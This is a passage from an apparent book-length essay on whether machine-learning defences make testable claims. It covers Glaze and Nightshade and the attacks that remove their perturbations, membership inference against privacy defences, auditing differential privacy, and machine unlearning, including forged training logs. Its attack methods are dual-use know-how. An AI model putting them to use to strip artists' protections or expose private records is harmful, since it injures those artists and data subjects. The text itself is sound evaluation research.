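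Each version of Sabre was testable, as was each excuse made by Lakatos's astronomer, and Carlini refuted the third version on the day its release was complete. The series was still degenerating in Lakatos's sense, since each change addressed the previous attack but failed against the next. By the end, the published figures did not match any single version of the software.

### Glaze and the imitation of style

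Success is harder to define for Glaze than for Sabre, whose critics could count wrong labels. Glaze is a free program from the University of Chicago that is meant to stop people from using AI to imitate an artist's style. An imitator further trains an image generator such as Stable Diffusion on about 20 of the artist's pictures, which takes less than 20 minutes on a home computer. Artists use Glaze to alter their pictures slightly before posting them, so that a model trained on the altered pictures learns the wrong style.

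Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, describe how the program chooses the alteration. It first makes a copy of the artwork x in some very different style T, such as Van Gogh's. It then looks for a small change δ that solves

minimise distance(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))), subject to |δ| < p.

Ω(x, T) is the repainted copy, and Φ converts a picture into the list of numbers that an image generator works with. The altered picture should therefore look like the original to a person but produce numbers close to those of the repainted copy. The parameter p limits the visible difference, and at the usual setting of 0.05, more than 92% of surveyed artists were willing to post the result.

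Shan and colleagues saw no way to define an artistic style mathematically, so they showed artists original works next to the imitations and asked how well the protection had worked. Artists judged it successful in 93.3% of cases with Glaze and 4.6% without it. The attackers they considered included a well-funded company that knew about Glaze and tried to remove its effects. The success rate stayed above 85% against the countermeasures they tested. They also warned that a future countermeasure might expose pictures that artists had already protected.

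An early attack called IMPRESS appeared later in 2023. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, ran its code and found that the attack had little effect for artists who were not already famous. They also criticised it for relying on automatic scores instead of human judges.

### The 2024 user study

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, designed their study to meet both objections. They tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist they trained a model on 18 protected pictures and another on the unprotected originals, and both models produced images for the same 10 prompts. Five people recruited online compared each pair of images, once for quality and once for style. The score for each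 question was

success rate = (judgements preferring the image trained on protected art) / 50.

A rate of 50% means that the protection made no visible difference, and a rate near 0% means that it worked very well.

The researchers tried ordinary training and four ways of weakening the protection, three of which only preprocessed the pictures with existing software. The best, noisy upscaling, had a median success rate above 40% against each of the three protection tools. Its success rate was similar for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), which addressed the complaint about IMPRESS.

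Glaze also did worse than expected when nobody tried to remove it. Judges preferred the image from a model trained on protected art over the one from a model trained on unprotected art 30% of the time. In the original Glaze survey, imitation succeeded in about 6% of cases with protection and failed in about 4% without it. Judges should prefer the first image only when one of these two things happens, so the rate should have been at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attributed the gap to small differences between their training program and the Glaze team's, which artists cannot control.

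A rate of 40% is below 50%, so some protection may have remained. With only 50 judgements per question, chance would typically move an artist's score by about seven percentage points. The judges were not artists. Hönig and colleagues had approached artists, but most were reluctant to join a study that would expose weaknesses in the tools. The researchers argued that ordinary people's opinions matter because they buy art. Some artists in the Glaze survey had doubted that the public would notice the differences they could see. But the two studies used different questions and different judges, and in Glaze's, a badly made imitation counted as a success for the protection. The 2024 results are good evidence against the claim that Glaze withstands determined imitators, but they don't show that the original 93.3% was wrong for the conditions in which the Glaze team measured it.

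### The Glaze team's reply

In a note on the study, the Glaze Project confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on version 1 of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. It also reported that the attack removes detail from the artwork along with the protection, which is a particular problem for faces and textured pictures. The team first tested its own imitation of the attack, then later added results from the researchers' code and acknowledged that their code produced better images.

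The team then released version 2.1, with changes aimed at this attack. The Glaze Project (2023) had already said in conference slides that it expected stronger attacks and would keep updating the program, and the new version had its own number, so this was not an ad hoc rescue in the way Sabre's revisions were. But the claim became harder to test, because the team replaced a percentage with a promise of "stronger protection than prior versions", with effects that vary by style and artist, and illustrated this with sample pictures. Under Lakatos's standard, version 2.1 would count as progress if it also resisted attacks that its designers had not yet seen.

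Updates can't protect pictures already online, because anyone may have saved a copy and can wait for an attack that works on the old version. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024), a co-author of the user study, compared this to breaking a widely used cipher. People can switch to a new cipher, but they can't protect encrypted files that others have already downloaded. He therefore saw no point in delaying publication until the Glaze team had a fix, although the researchers did send the team a draft.

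### Nightshade and LightShed

The same Chicago group's other program, Nightshade, is meant to punish companies that train on pictures without permission. It alters pictures so that a model trained on them learns false associations for particular words. *Nightshade* (2023) called this a "powerful disincentive" to ignoring artists' wishes. It argued that even a company that could detect the altered pictures would have to leave them out of its training data, which is what the artists wanted.

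Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) tested that argument in *LightShed*. They used protection programs to alter pictures, then trained a system to recognise the alterations. It identified 99.98% of the pictures altered with Nightshade and flagged no clean ones. Nightshade's argument already allowed for detection, but LightShed also removes the alterations, so a company could clean the pictures and train on them anyway. This refutes the idea that detected pictures are necessarily lost to the company. It is harder to test whether Nightshade still deters anyone, because its designers never said how large a cost would count as a disincentive.

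Foerster and colleagues also reported that LightShed works against Glaze. The University of Cambridge, where Foerster was a doctoral student, put the combined downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at almost nine million. The Glaze Project doesn't include LightShed among the known attacks on its website, which are only IMPRESS and noisy upscaling. It also tells artists there that compressing an image or adding noise does not "break" Glaze. Hönig and colleagues had found that added noise alone significantly weakened the protection. Both statements could be true, because the Glaze Project doesn't say on the website how much weakening would count as a break.

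### The case for partial protection

The Glaze Project took the user study to mean that imperfect protection is worse than none, and strongly disagreed. It argued that virus scanners and spam filters are also imperfect, but people are better off with them. Artists are losing work now, while lawsuits and legislation take years, and many artists can't just stop posting pictures. In the 2023 survey, over half of the artists who post online expected to remove or reduce their online work because of AI, and 55% of those thought this would significantly harm their careers.

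Some evidence supports this. Even in the 2024 study, judges preferred the imitation based on unprotected art 70% of the time when the imitator made no attempt to get around Glaze. An imitator unwilling to make that effort may well give up or choose another artist. Newer versions of Glaze can also protect new work, and over 40% of artists with work online expected to add more than a quarter of their existing total each year. Shan and colleagues found that artists still rated the protection successful 87.2% of the time when only a quarter of an artist's pictures were protected, but that result predates noisy upscaling.

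The comparison with virus scanners is weaker, because an updated scanner protects the whole computer from then on, while an updated Glaze does not protect a picture that an imitator has already saved. Hönig and colleagues were also more careful than the reply suggests. They warned that a tool can leave artists worse off if it persuades them to post work they would otherwise have kept private. An artist who would have posted the picture anyway loses only a little image quality and some time.

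The disagreement therefore depends largely on what artists believe about Glaze's protection when they use it. The Glaze team has repeatedly told them that the protection isn't permanent, but a general warning is easy to ignore, and artists have no way to check how vulnerable their own style is. Researchers could survey users on whether they post more because of Glaze and what they expect it to prevent. If most of them understand the limits and would post anyway, the team is right to keep offering it.

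### Rules for revising a claim

Designers can avoid much of this trouble by tying each claim to a fixed version of the defence, including its settings and any trained model. Sabre's designers released no trained model for CIFAR-10 until the third version, so Carlini had to train his own, which left room to argue that he had tested the wrong model. Each later version needs its own evaluation. Attackers can likewise fix the version and settings of their tools. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) used an unmodified copy of LightShed to examine images protected with Glaze, Nightshade or both, and kept its original detection thresholds to avoid biasing the results.

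Designers should also publish their code. The Glaze Project keeps its code private to make adaptive attacks harder, but this did not stop noisy upscaling or LightShed, since anyone can run the program and study its output. The secrecy did force Hönig and colleagues to test Glaze as a closed-source Windows application. The argument for restricting attack tools is better, because imitators could use them directly. The LightShed team gives its code only to researchers who ask for it.

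If a defence depends on a secret, its designers should specify what the secret is, how to generate a new one, and how they tried to extract it using the access they allow attackers. AI-Guardian's designers specified only what the secret was.

Finally, every change to a claim needs a date and a reason, and the old claim should remain visible with a note of what refuted it. An entry for Glaze might read: "June 2024. Noisy upscaling defeats version 1.1 for many artists. Pictures protected with that version remain exposed, even if you replace them." For version 2.1, the team could add a prediction that, over the next year, artists will prefer imitations trained on unprotected originals to those trained on protected copies at least 80% of the time, whatever processing the imitator applies. Anyone with a panel of artists could then try to refute it.

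## Privacy claims that rest on measured leakage, 2022 to 2026

Researchers who design privacy defences for machine learning usually report measured leakage as a percentage. They train a model with the defence, run known membership inference attacks on it, and call the method private if the attacks do little better than guessing. The privacy claims for Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing user chats, also rest on measured leakage. Glaze's designers, by contrast, eventually replaced a percentage with a promise of stronger protection.

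Designers of heuristic defences give up the guarantee of differential privacy in the hope of a more accurate model. The privacy claims for these defences rest on measuring leakage with attacks, but an attack can miss leakage, and the result also depends on whose records the researchers examine.

### One record in a thousand

Suppose a developer trains a model on a random half of 1,000 records. An attacker can always tell whether one particular record was in the training half, but can only guess about the other 999. The attacker's average accuracy is 50.05%, almost the same as guessing, even though that one record is exposed.

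A stricter score is the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, usually 0.1%. Guesses that are often wrong are little use to an attacker, or to a plaintiff trying to prove that a company trained on their work. But in this example, the stricter score also looks reassuring. The attacker identifies the exposed record whenever it is in the training half and picks 0.1% of the others at random, which gives an average true positive rate of about 0.2%. If the developer adds 99,000 safe records, the rate falls to 0.101%, although the exposed person is no safer.

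In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) described an extreme, imaginary defence that publishes only whether one chosen person's record is in the data. It passes the usual evaluations if the dataset has enough records. They argued that people want to know whether an attacker can identify their own record, and care little about the share of other people's records that leak.

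An attack called LiRA has been used to measure how unevenly a real model leaks. The attacker trains many models, some with a given picture and some without, and records how confidently each one labels it. They then fit a bell curve to each group's scores and check which curve better explains the score of the model under attack. Across CIFAR-10, LiRA had a true positive rate of 4% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. For the most exposed picture, measured over almost 20,000 models, the true positive rate was 99.9%. The most exposed pictures were mostly mislabelled or odd, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land.

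### Five defences measured again

Aerni and colleagues found three faults in the way researchers had tested privacy defences. The tests averaged leakage over all records, used attacks that were weak or not adapted to the defence, and compared the defences with poorly tuned versions of differential privacy, which made differential privacy look worse than it was.

Training 20,000 models for every defence would have taken too much computation, so the evaluation used 64 models for each, with 500 planted records, called canaries, that imitated the most exposed records. Mislabelled pictures worked well as canaries for several defences, but a defence that ignores labels needed unusual pictures. The table gives true positive rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

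| Defence | Intended protection | Usual test | Canaries, adapted attack | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Makes the model less confident and scrambles its scores | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
| RelaxLoss | Stops the model from fitting its training data too closely | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| SELENA | Trains a final model on the answers of models that had not seen the record | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
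| Data-free distillation | Trains a final model only on synthetic pictures | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| Self-supervised learning (SimCLR) | Learns most of what it knows without labels | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.1% |
| DP-SGD, ε above 3,000 | Limits each record's influence and adds noise | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| DP-SGD, ε above 100 million | The same, with less protection | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
| No defence | None | 13.4% | 100.0% | 94.1% |

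Data-free distillation looked like the safest of the five defences in the usual test, but it exposed the canaries more than any of the others except RelaxLoss. Some researchers had considered distillation private because the synthetic pictures looked nothing like the real ones.

HAMP scrambles the scores that LiRA relies on but keeps the model's chosen label. Aerni and colleagues therefore ignored the scores and checked how many of 18 slightly altered copies of a picture the model labelled correctly. This almost tripled the measured leakage before they planted any canaries, so HAMP's low figure was partly due to a poor attack.

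SELENA came with a partial proof of privacy. It trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model on their predictions. The predictions for each picture come only from models that weren't trained on it. SELENA's designers proved that these predictions reveal nothing about whether that picture was in the data, but the proof doesn't cover what they reveal about similar pictures. If a mislabelled picture has a near-duplicate, models trained on the mislabelled picture will predict its wrong label for the near-duplicate and pass that label on to the final model. The designers had thought such pairs unlikely, but Aerni and colleagues found some in CIFAR-10, including a bird that closely resembles another bird labelled "airplane".

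Both tests of RelaxLoss and of data-free distillation used the LiRA attack, and the increase in measured leakage came from measuring different records. A designer who had claimed only a low average could correctly reply that the average is still low, but a low average guarantees nothing for any particular person. A designer who wants to promise more has to say whether the property covers the average record or every record.

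DP-SGD is the standard way to train a model with differential privacy. At each step it shortens any per-example gradient that exceeds a fixed length, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. None of the five earlier evaluations had compared its defence with a DP-SGD model above 80% accuracy. Aerni and colleagues tuned DP-SGD for accuracy and accepted a worthless guarantee, since ε = 3,000 allows one person's data to make an outcome e^3,000 times as likely. They evaluated it as a heuristic defence, and it still leaked far less than the others. HAMP exposed about ten times as many canaries as the first DP-SGD model, at slightly lower accuracy.

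These DP-SGD figures are also only measurements on one image dataset, and a better attack might raise them. When Aerni and colleagues increased DP-SGD's accuracy to 91.8%, the attack identified 63.2% of canaries. They cited theoretical work suggesting that very accurate classifiers may have to memorise some rare examples, in which case no defence could protect everyone at that accuracy.

### The dispute over dataset condensation

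*Privacy for Free*, by Dong, Zhao and Lyu, won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML 2022, a leading machine learning conference. It studied dataset condensation, which replaces a large training set with a small synthetic one. Other researchers had invented the technique to speed up training, and Dong and colleagues argued that it also protects privacy. Their stated threat model assumes an attacker who sees the synthetic images and the trained model, knows what kind of data the originals were, and has unlimited computing power.

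Dong and colleagues' main evidence for the privacy of dataset condensation was a low attack advantage, which is twice the amount by which the attacker's accuracy exceeds 50%. On CIFAR-10 they reported an advantage of 1.06% against condensation and 92.8% against a naive method that trains on a random 1% of the real images. *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"* (Carlini, Feldman and Nasr, 2022) showed that this comparison was unfair, because Dong and colleagues had tested condensation on all the images but the naive method only on the chosen 1% and an equal number of others. Over all the images, the advantage against the naive method is 1.6%. The figure for condensation had a margin of error of 1.2 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

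The naive method still exposes the images it picks. The 92.8% measures the risk to those images, while the 1.6% averages that risk over many images the model never saw. When Dong and colleagues started condensation from real images and tested it on those images, they also found leakage comparable to the naive method's.

Carlini and colleagues also disputed that the privacy came without a loss of accuracy. Condensation gave 59% accuracy, while earlier work with differential privacy had reached 64% at ε = 2 with an attack advantage below 0.8%. They objected to the theoretical argument because it assumed that training selects models by a formula already known to give differential privacy. They then built two datasets that differed by one image, so that one class had a single example in the first and two in the second. An attacker could tell which dataset a model was trained on 100% of the time.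 The datasets were contrived, but differential privacy has to hold for every pair of datasets that differ by one example.

Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, repeated the test with mislabelled canaries. When Dong and colleagues' main condensation method started from private images, the attack identified 18.02% of the canaries at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Starting from random noise cut this to 0.24%, but accuracy fell from 84% to 73%. Some other methods leaked little by this measure even though their synthetic images looked almost identical to private ones. The attacker in this test had only the final model, so the test did not measure what someone who receives the synthetic images could learn by looking at them.

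Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Black Box into White Box*, gave their attacker the synthetic images. The attacker trains a model on them and watches how its error falls, which reveals the condensation method and the type of network the owner used. The attacker can then train a close copy of the owner's model and study it with white-box access. Chen and colleagues reported that they could infer membership and recover private samples this way. A claim to have recovered someone's photograph needs to be defined as clearly as a claim to have protected it, but they counted an image as recovered if the owner's model put it in the intended class. A convincing picture of a cat could therefore count without matching any cat in the private data. They also measured how close the images came to real ones, which is better evidence.

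### Similarity scores for synthetic data

Companies that sell software for making synthetic tables, such as artificial patient records, often rely on a simpler check, which measures how close the synthetic records come to real ones. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) examined twelve of these companies in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*. Five did not offer differential privacy and relied on such checks. Almost all twelve claimed to comply with privacy laws.

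The most popular score is the distance to the closest record. The company sets aside some real records, called the holdout set, and trains its generator on the rest. It measures the distance from each synthetic record to the nearest training record and takes the 5th percentile of those distances. It then calculates the same figure for the distances from the holdout records to the training records. The synthetic table passes if its figure is at least as large, which means its closest records are no closer to the training data than those of the holdout set.

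The score detects crude copying, and *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, a 2025 overview, calls it quantitative and easy to interpret. But Ganev and De Cristofaro pointed out that a company could pass by publishing the entire holdout set as its "synthetic" data, because the two sets of distances would be identical. It could also pass by publishing barely altered copies of every unusual person's record in the training data, provided it added enough copies of one ordinary record to outweigh them.

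They also attacked systems that let customers check any table and see its scores. An attacker needs only two queries to learn whether a target was in the training data. The attacker adds the target's record to a synthetic table and checks whether the share of exact matches with the training data changes. A longer attack reconstructed between 78% and 100% of the outliers. A vendor might reply that a hospital can publish one table and keep the scores private.

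That reply does not apply to the attacks in *The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025), which needed no access to the scores. Yao and colleagues generated more than 10,000 synthetic datasets, most of which passed the tests. In one experiment they attacked each of 1,000 census records in turn. Every dataset passed, but for 54 of the records the attack scored at least 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

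The most exposed record in the study belonged to the only person in the census data whose native country was the Netherlands. When the training data included this record, 92% of the synthetic datasets contained somebody from the Netherlands, compared with none when it was left out. A Dutch record in the synthetic data therefore reveals that this person's record was in the training data. The distance score missed this leak because the synthetic Dutch records differed from the real one in other columns.

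Anyone can check whether a table passes a distance test, but passing doesn't establish that the table is private. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) nevertheless cited such distances as evidence of "strong privacy behaviour" with as few as 30 training records. *Categorical Prior Lock-in* (2026) used distance only for screening and also ran two membership inference attacks.

### Deriving a bound on epsilon

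A membership inference attack can refute a claim of differential privacy. An auditor trains many models on one dataset and many on the same dataset plus one extra record, and the attack reports for every model whether the extra record was present. By the definition of differential privacy, the attack's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) must satisfy

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

Subtracting δ, dividing by the false positive rate and taking the logarithm gives

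ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

Suppose δ is close to zero and the two rates are 5% and 0.1%. Their ratio is 50, so ε is at least ln 50, or about 3.9, which refutes a claim of ε = 1. A claim of ε = 5 is consistent with this result, but the audit hasn't confirmed it, since another attack or another record might produce a higher ratio.

Dong and colleagues reported an "empirical" ε of 2.30 for condensation and treated it as a guarantee. Carlini and colleagues objected that an attack can only give a lower bound on ε. The 2.30 was not a valid lower bound either, because it came from a single point on the results of one attack, with no allowance for chance.

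Auditors allow for luck by using a confidence interval to replace the measured true positive rate with a cautious lower limit and the measured false positive rate with a cautious upper limit. The usual method, published by Clopper and Pearson in 1934, sets the upper limit at the highest rate that would still have a 2.5% chance of producing so few false positives. It sets the lower limit in the same way.

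With 1,000 models per dataset, rates of 5% and 0.1% mean 50 true positives and one false positive. The lower limit on the true positive rate is about 3.7% and the upper limit on the false positive rate is about 0.56%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that ε is at least 1.9. This still refutes a claim that ε is 1, but by a much smaller margin than the estimate of 3.9 from the raw rates. With 100 models per dataset, five true positives and no false positives give limits of about 1.6% and 3.6%, which can't refute any claimed ε, even though the raw rates give an infinite estimate.

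### The 2022 audit

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, used this method to test backpropagation clipping, a new form of differentially private training by Timothy Stevens and colleagues. The published program reached 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits with a claimed ε of 0.21 and δ of 0.00001. At those values, an attack's true positive rate can be at most about 1.23 times its false positive rate, plus δ.

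The auditors needed a record whose presence in the training data would be easy to detect. They mislabelled 25 images in turn, trained 1,000 models with each, and kept the image that gave the strongest result, adding a checkerboard pattern to its corner. Their attack classified the image as present if the model's loss on it was below a threshold, which they chose using another 2,000 models. They discarded all these models before testing the claim, because reusing them would have exaggerated the leakage.

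The researchers trained 100,000 new models with the image and 100,000 without it. The attack classified the image as present in the training data for 4,922 models in the first group and 174 in the second. To allow for sampling error, the researchers replaced these counts with a lower bound of 4,491 and an upper bound of 274. They concluded that ε was above 2.79, with less than a one in ten billion chance of error. Training 1,000 models would have been enough to refute the claimed ε of 0.21 with 99% confidence, and would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor.

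The fault was in the code, which processed images in batches of 4,096 and averaged their losses. This divided each image's gradient by 4,096 before the code limited its size. The code also divided the limit by 4,096 when it calculated how much noise to add, so it added only 1/4,096 of the noise required. Stevens and colleagues acknowledged the error and began increasing the noise, which lowers accuracy considerably. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other software.

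The claim's meaning was clear because it gave two numbers and covered every pair of datasets that differ by one record. Stevens and colleagues had also published their code and settings, which made the audit much easier.

### Cheaper audits

Few developers can afford to train a large model thousands of times to audit its privacy. A 2023 method by Milad Nasr and colleagues needs only two training runs if the auditor can watch every update to the model. They used it to find bugs that earlier audits had missed.

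In 2023, Thomas Steinke and colleagues reduced the number of training runs needed to audit a differential privacy claim to one. The auditor flips a coin for each of many planted records to decide whether to include it, trains one model, and then guesses which records were included. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, each guess is right with a probability of at most e/(1 + e), or about 73%. An auditor who guesses 90 out of 100 correctly can reject the claim that training met those values.

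One-run audits can miss serious leaks. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) investigated this limit after earlier experiments suggested that, for some algorithms, such audits fall short of the true ε even with many planted records. For example, the model that exposes one record in 1,000 has no finite ε when δ is zero, but an auditor who guesses whether each record was included will get only about half of them right. An auditor who guesses only about the exposed record will be right, but one correct guess is weak evidence of a leak because a random guess has a 50% chance of being right.

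Real software also combines many steps, which makes it hard to find a fault from inputs and outputs alone. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) proposed grey-box audits, which also use some knowledge of a program's inner workings. The goal is a "privacy debugger" that programmers can use while writing software.

### What a valid guarantee covers

A privacy guarantee may cover only part of a system, even when the proof and code are correct. Ganev and De Cristofaro's attacks still worked on generators trained with differential privacy, because the similarity scores came from the real records without added noise. In 2023, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues showed that removing duplicates before private training can invalidate the guarantee. One person's record may determine whether the program deletes other people's records, so its effect on the training data is no longer limited to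 one record.

A privacy guarantee can hold and still mislead people about which data it protects. Developers often train a model on a large public dataset first, then adapt it to sensitive data with differential privacy. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reported that language models adapted this way lost only a little performance. But in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) questioned whether developers should call the resulting model private if the public dataset came from the web.

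Suppose a company pretrains a model on web pages, one of which contains a woman's phone number that somebody posted without her consent. The company then fine-tunes the model on hospital letters with differential privacy at ε = 1. If the model reveals her number, it hasn't violated the guarantee, which covers only the letters. She would reasonably object to calling the model private. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini warned that such cases could erode public trust in differential privacy. The company could avoid misleading her by stating that the guarantee covers only the hospital letters.

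"Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining" (2022) questions whether the standard tests show how well pretraining on public data, then fine-tuning with differential privacy, works on sensitive data. A model pretrained on web photographs may do well on CIFAR-10 because the web is full of similar pictures, but medical scans may be rare there. Pretraining also helps most with the largest models, which people can't run on their own devices. To use one, they have to send their data to a company with bigger computers, and the privacy guarantee for the training data does not protect what they send.

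## Claims that data was deleted from a model or used to train it, 2021 to 2026

Privacy laws in the European Union and California give people a right to have their personal data erased. A woman whose phone number a model learned from a web page might ask the company that trained the model to delete it. The company can easily remove the page from its files, but the page has already influenced the model's parameters. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. If the company says it has done this, she can't tell whether that is true by looking at the model. An author who suspects that a company trained a model on her novel has a similar problem, because both would need to know how the model would have turned out without the data.

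### Exact unlearning

Comparing the company's model with one retrained without the record doesn't settle the matter. Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore defined deletion by comparing probabilities. Let A be the training algorithm, D the dataset, x the record and U the deletion procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for every set S of possible models,

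Pr[U(A(D), x) ∈ S] = Pr[A(D without x) ∈ S].

In approximate unlearning, the probability of any given outcome after unlearning may be at most e^ε times its probability after retraining without the deleted data, plus δ, and vice versa, as in differential privacy. Some researchers require only that the parameters be close to those of a retrained model. Differential privacy can't replace exact unlearning, because it limits a record's influence without removing it. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, no record would have any influence, but the model would learn nothing.

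A model can satisfy this definition and still give the right answer for a deleted record. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model trained without the record may still get it right by generalising from others. After someone deletes an ordinary cat photograph, the model should still call it a cat. But if the photograph was mislabelled "chair", a model would probably repeat that label only if it had trained on the photograph.

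Retraining from scratch satisfies the definition but is expensive. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the cost by training in pieces:

1. Divide the records at random into shards, with each record in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, without sharing anything between the models.
3. Within each shard, add the records one slice at a time, and save the parameters before each new slice.
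4. To classify an input, let the models vote.

To delete a record, the company takes the one model trained on that record's shard, reloads the parameters saved before training on the record's slice, and retrains from there without the record. The other models were not trained on the record, so they need no retraining. With 20 shards, one deletion requires retraining on at most a twentieth of the data, and starting from the saved parameters cuts the work by about another third on average.

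The speedup shrinks when many deletion requests arrive together, because they fall in different shards. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues handled eight requests on shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, they handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining. The model's five best guesses also included the right label 19 percentage points less often, because each shard held too few pictures of each kind. Starting from a model pretrained on other data reduced the 19-point drop to about two points.

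Their threat model assumes an honest company. They wrote that the evidence for deletion "takes the form of a training algorithm", which guarantees exact unlearning if the company implements it correctly, but the user has to trust that the company ran it.

### One model with two possible histories

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) considers a dishonest company that keeps its old model and pretends to have retrained it. As evidence, the company submits a training log that lists the batch of records used in each step and the resulting parameters. An auditor recomputes every step and accepts the log if the results match it to within a small error.

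Each training step uses only the average gradient of the batch:

new parameters = old parameters − η × (average gradient),

where η is a small fixed number. Suppose a model has a single parameter, now at 1.00, and η is 0.01. A batch of three records with gradients of 2, 4 and 6 has an average of 4, so the parameter falls to 0.96. A batch with gradients of 3, 4 and 5 would have the same effect. If a user wants the record with gradient 6 deleted, the company can write the other batch in the log and leave the model alone.

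Real models have thousands or billions of parameters, so two batches rarely match exactly. Thudi and colleagues drew many random batches from the remaining records, computed the step each would have produced, and chose the closest to the real one. A company would have to repeat this for every step that used the record. A close match is easier to find with larger batches, because averages over more records vary less. If the steps produced by single records have a total variance of σ², the probability that the step from a random batch of b records lies more than r from the average step is at most σ²/(b × r²). Thudi and colleagues used this bound to prove that, for any permitted error above zero, large enough batches from the same source can almost certainly replace one another. On a small network for handwritten digits, batches of 1,000 produced errors of about 10^-6.

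Training with or without a given record can produce the same parameters, so inspecting them can't prove that the record was deleted. Thudi and colleagues concluded that the only auditable claim a company can make is that it ran a particular algorithm, designed so that outsiders can check that it was run.

They also argued that approximate unlearning is ill-defined, because a company could satisfy the definition by doing nothing. This is a strong objection to any definition that requires only that retraining could have produced the given model. It is weaker against the definition based on probabilities, because two procedures can produce the same model with different probabilities, provided that the training algorithm is fixed in advance, including how it picks its batches. However, the objection still holds in practice, because a user who receives one model sees only one outcome and not the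 probabilities behind it.

### Catching a forged log

The forged logs produced so far may not fool a careful auditor. Teodora Baluta and colleagues argued that an auditor with the original hardware, software and random seeds should accept no error, and proved that existing forging methods can't achieve zero error. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, thought this standard too strict, because auditors often lack the original hardware and different processors add numbers in different orders. They measured how large the errors are when nothing has been forged.

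On a small network trained on digits, recomputing an honest log gave errors of about 10^-8 on the same type of processor and 10^-7 on another. When a forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in two of the three number formats tested, and about 100 times in the least precise one. Replacing a single record produced an error close to an honest one at some steps, but nearly 100,000 times too large at others. Training uses each record once in every pass through the data, so the forger has to succeed many times.

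The claim that a training log is genuine is falsifiable if the auditor fixes the permitted error beforehand, but the right limit is hard to choose. Suliman and colleagues describe an auditor who sets it at 10^-8 after tests on one processor. An honest company that trained on a different processor might produce errors of 10^-6 and fail, while a log forged with a better method might pass. Suliman and colleagues suspect that perfect forgeries made of valid images are too hard to compute, but they haven't proved it.

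Thudi and colleagues had suggested cryptographic proofs that a company carried out a computation, but warned that these would not be enough, since the company could actually train on the substitute batch. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies the idea using zero-knowledge proofs, which can verify a computation without revealing the data. It defines forgery as a game and proposes countermeasures to two known attacks.

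Another approach is to test the model's outputs. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions of unlearning based on a retrained model "generally not auditable" and proposes a statistical condition on outputs instead. But the company controls the outputs. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) found that image classifiers that had not unlearned the data could be made to pass existing output checks about 97% of the time.

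### Removing a book or a subject

Developers of language models also use "unlearning" for removing a whole subject, such as the Harry Potter books or knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling it "untraining" to remove listed records and keeping "unlearning" for removing a concept. They define successful unlearning by comparison with a model trained without any example of the concept, including examples the developer didn't list.

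In practice nobody can list all the examples to remove. For Harry Potter, they might include only the novels, or also reviews, fan fiction and every newspaper article that mentions Hogwarts. Each choice gives a different reference model. Suppose a model trained without the novels would correctly answer 60 of 100 questions about the plot, because its training data included the reviews, while a model trained without any mention of Harry Potter would answer five. If a developer's model answers 30 after unlearning, it has lost too much by the first standard and too little by the second.

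Deletion is even harder to define for hazardous subjects, because a fact about a dangerous virus may also be part of ordinary medicine. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this point as part of a wider argument about vague goals in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They add that training a comparison model without the data in question is expensive. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that the field also lacks standardized ways to evaluate unlearning.

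A method can succeed at one task and fail at the other. If a membership test can't detect the listed passages, the developer may have untrained them, but the model may still know the same facts from other pages. Triantafillou and colleagues also cite experiments on corrupted training data, in which methods designed for a complete list of the corrupted records failed badly when researchers had found only some of them.

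They acknowledge the view that new terms are unnecessary if every paper states its problem clearly. Clear statements would be enough to make each paper's claim testable, though a shared vocabulary would make methods easier to compare.

### Refusing to answer and not knowing

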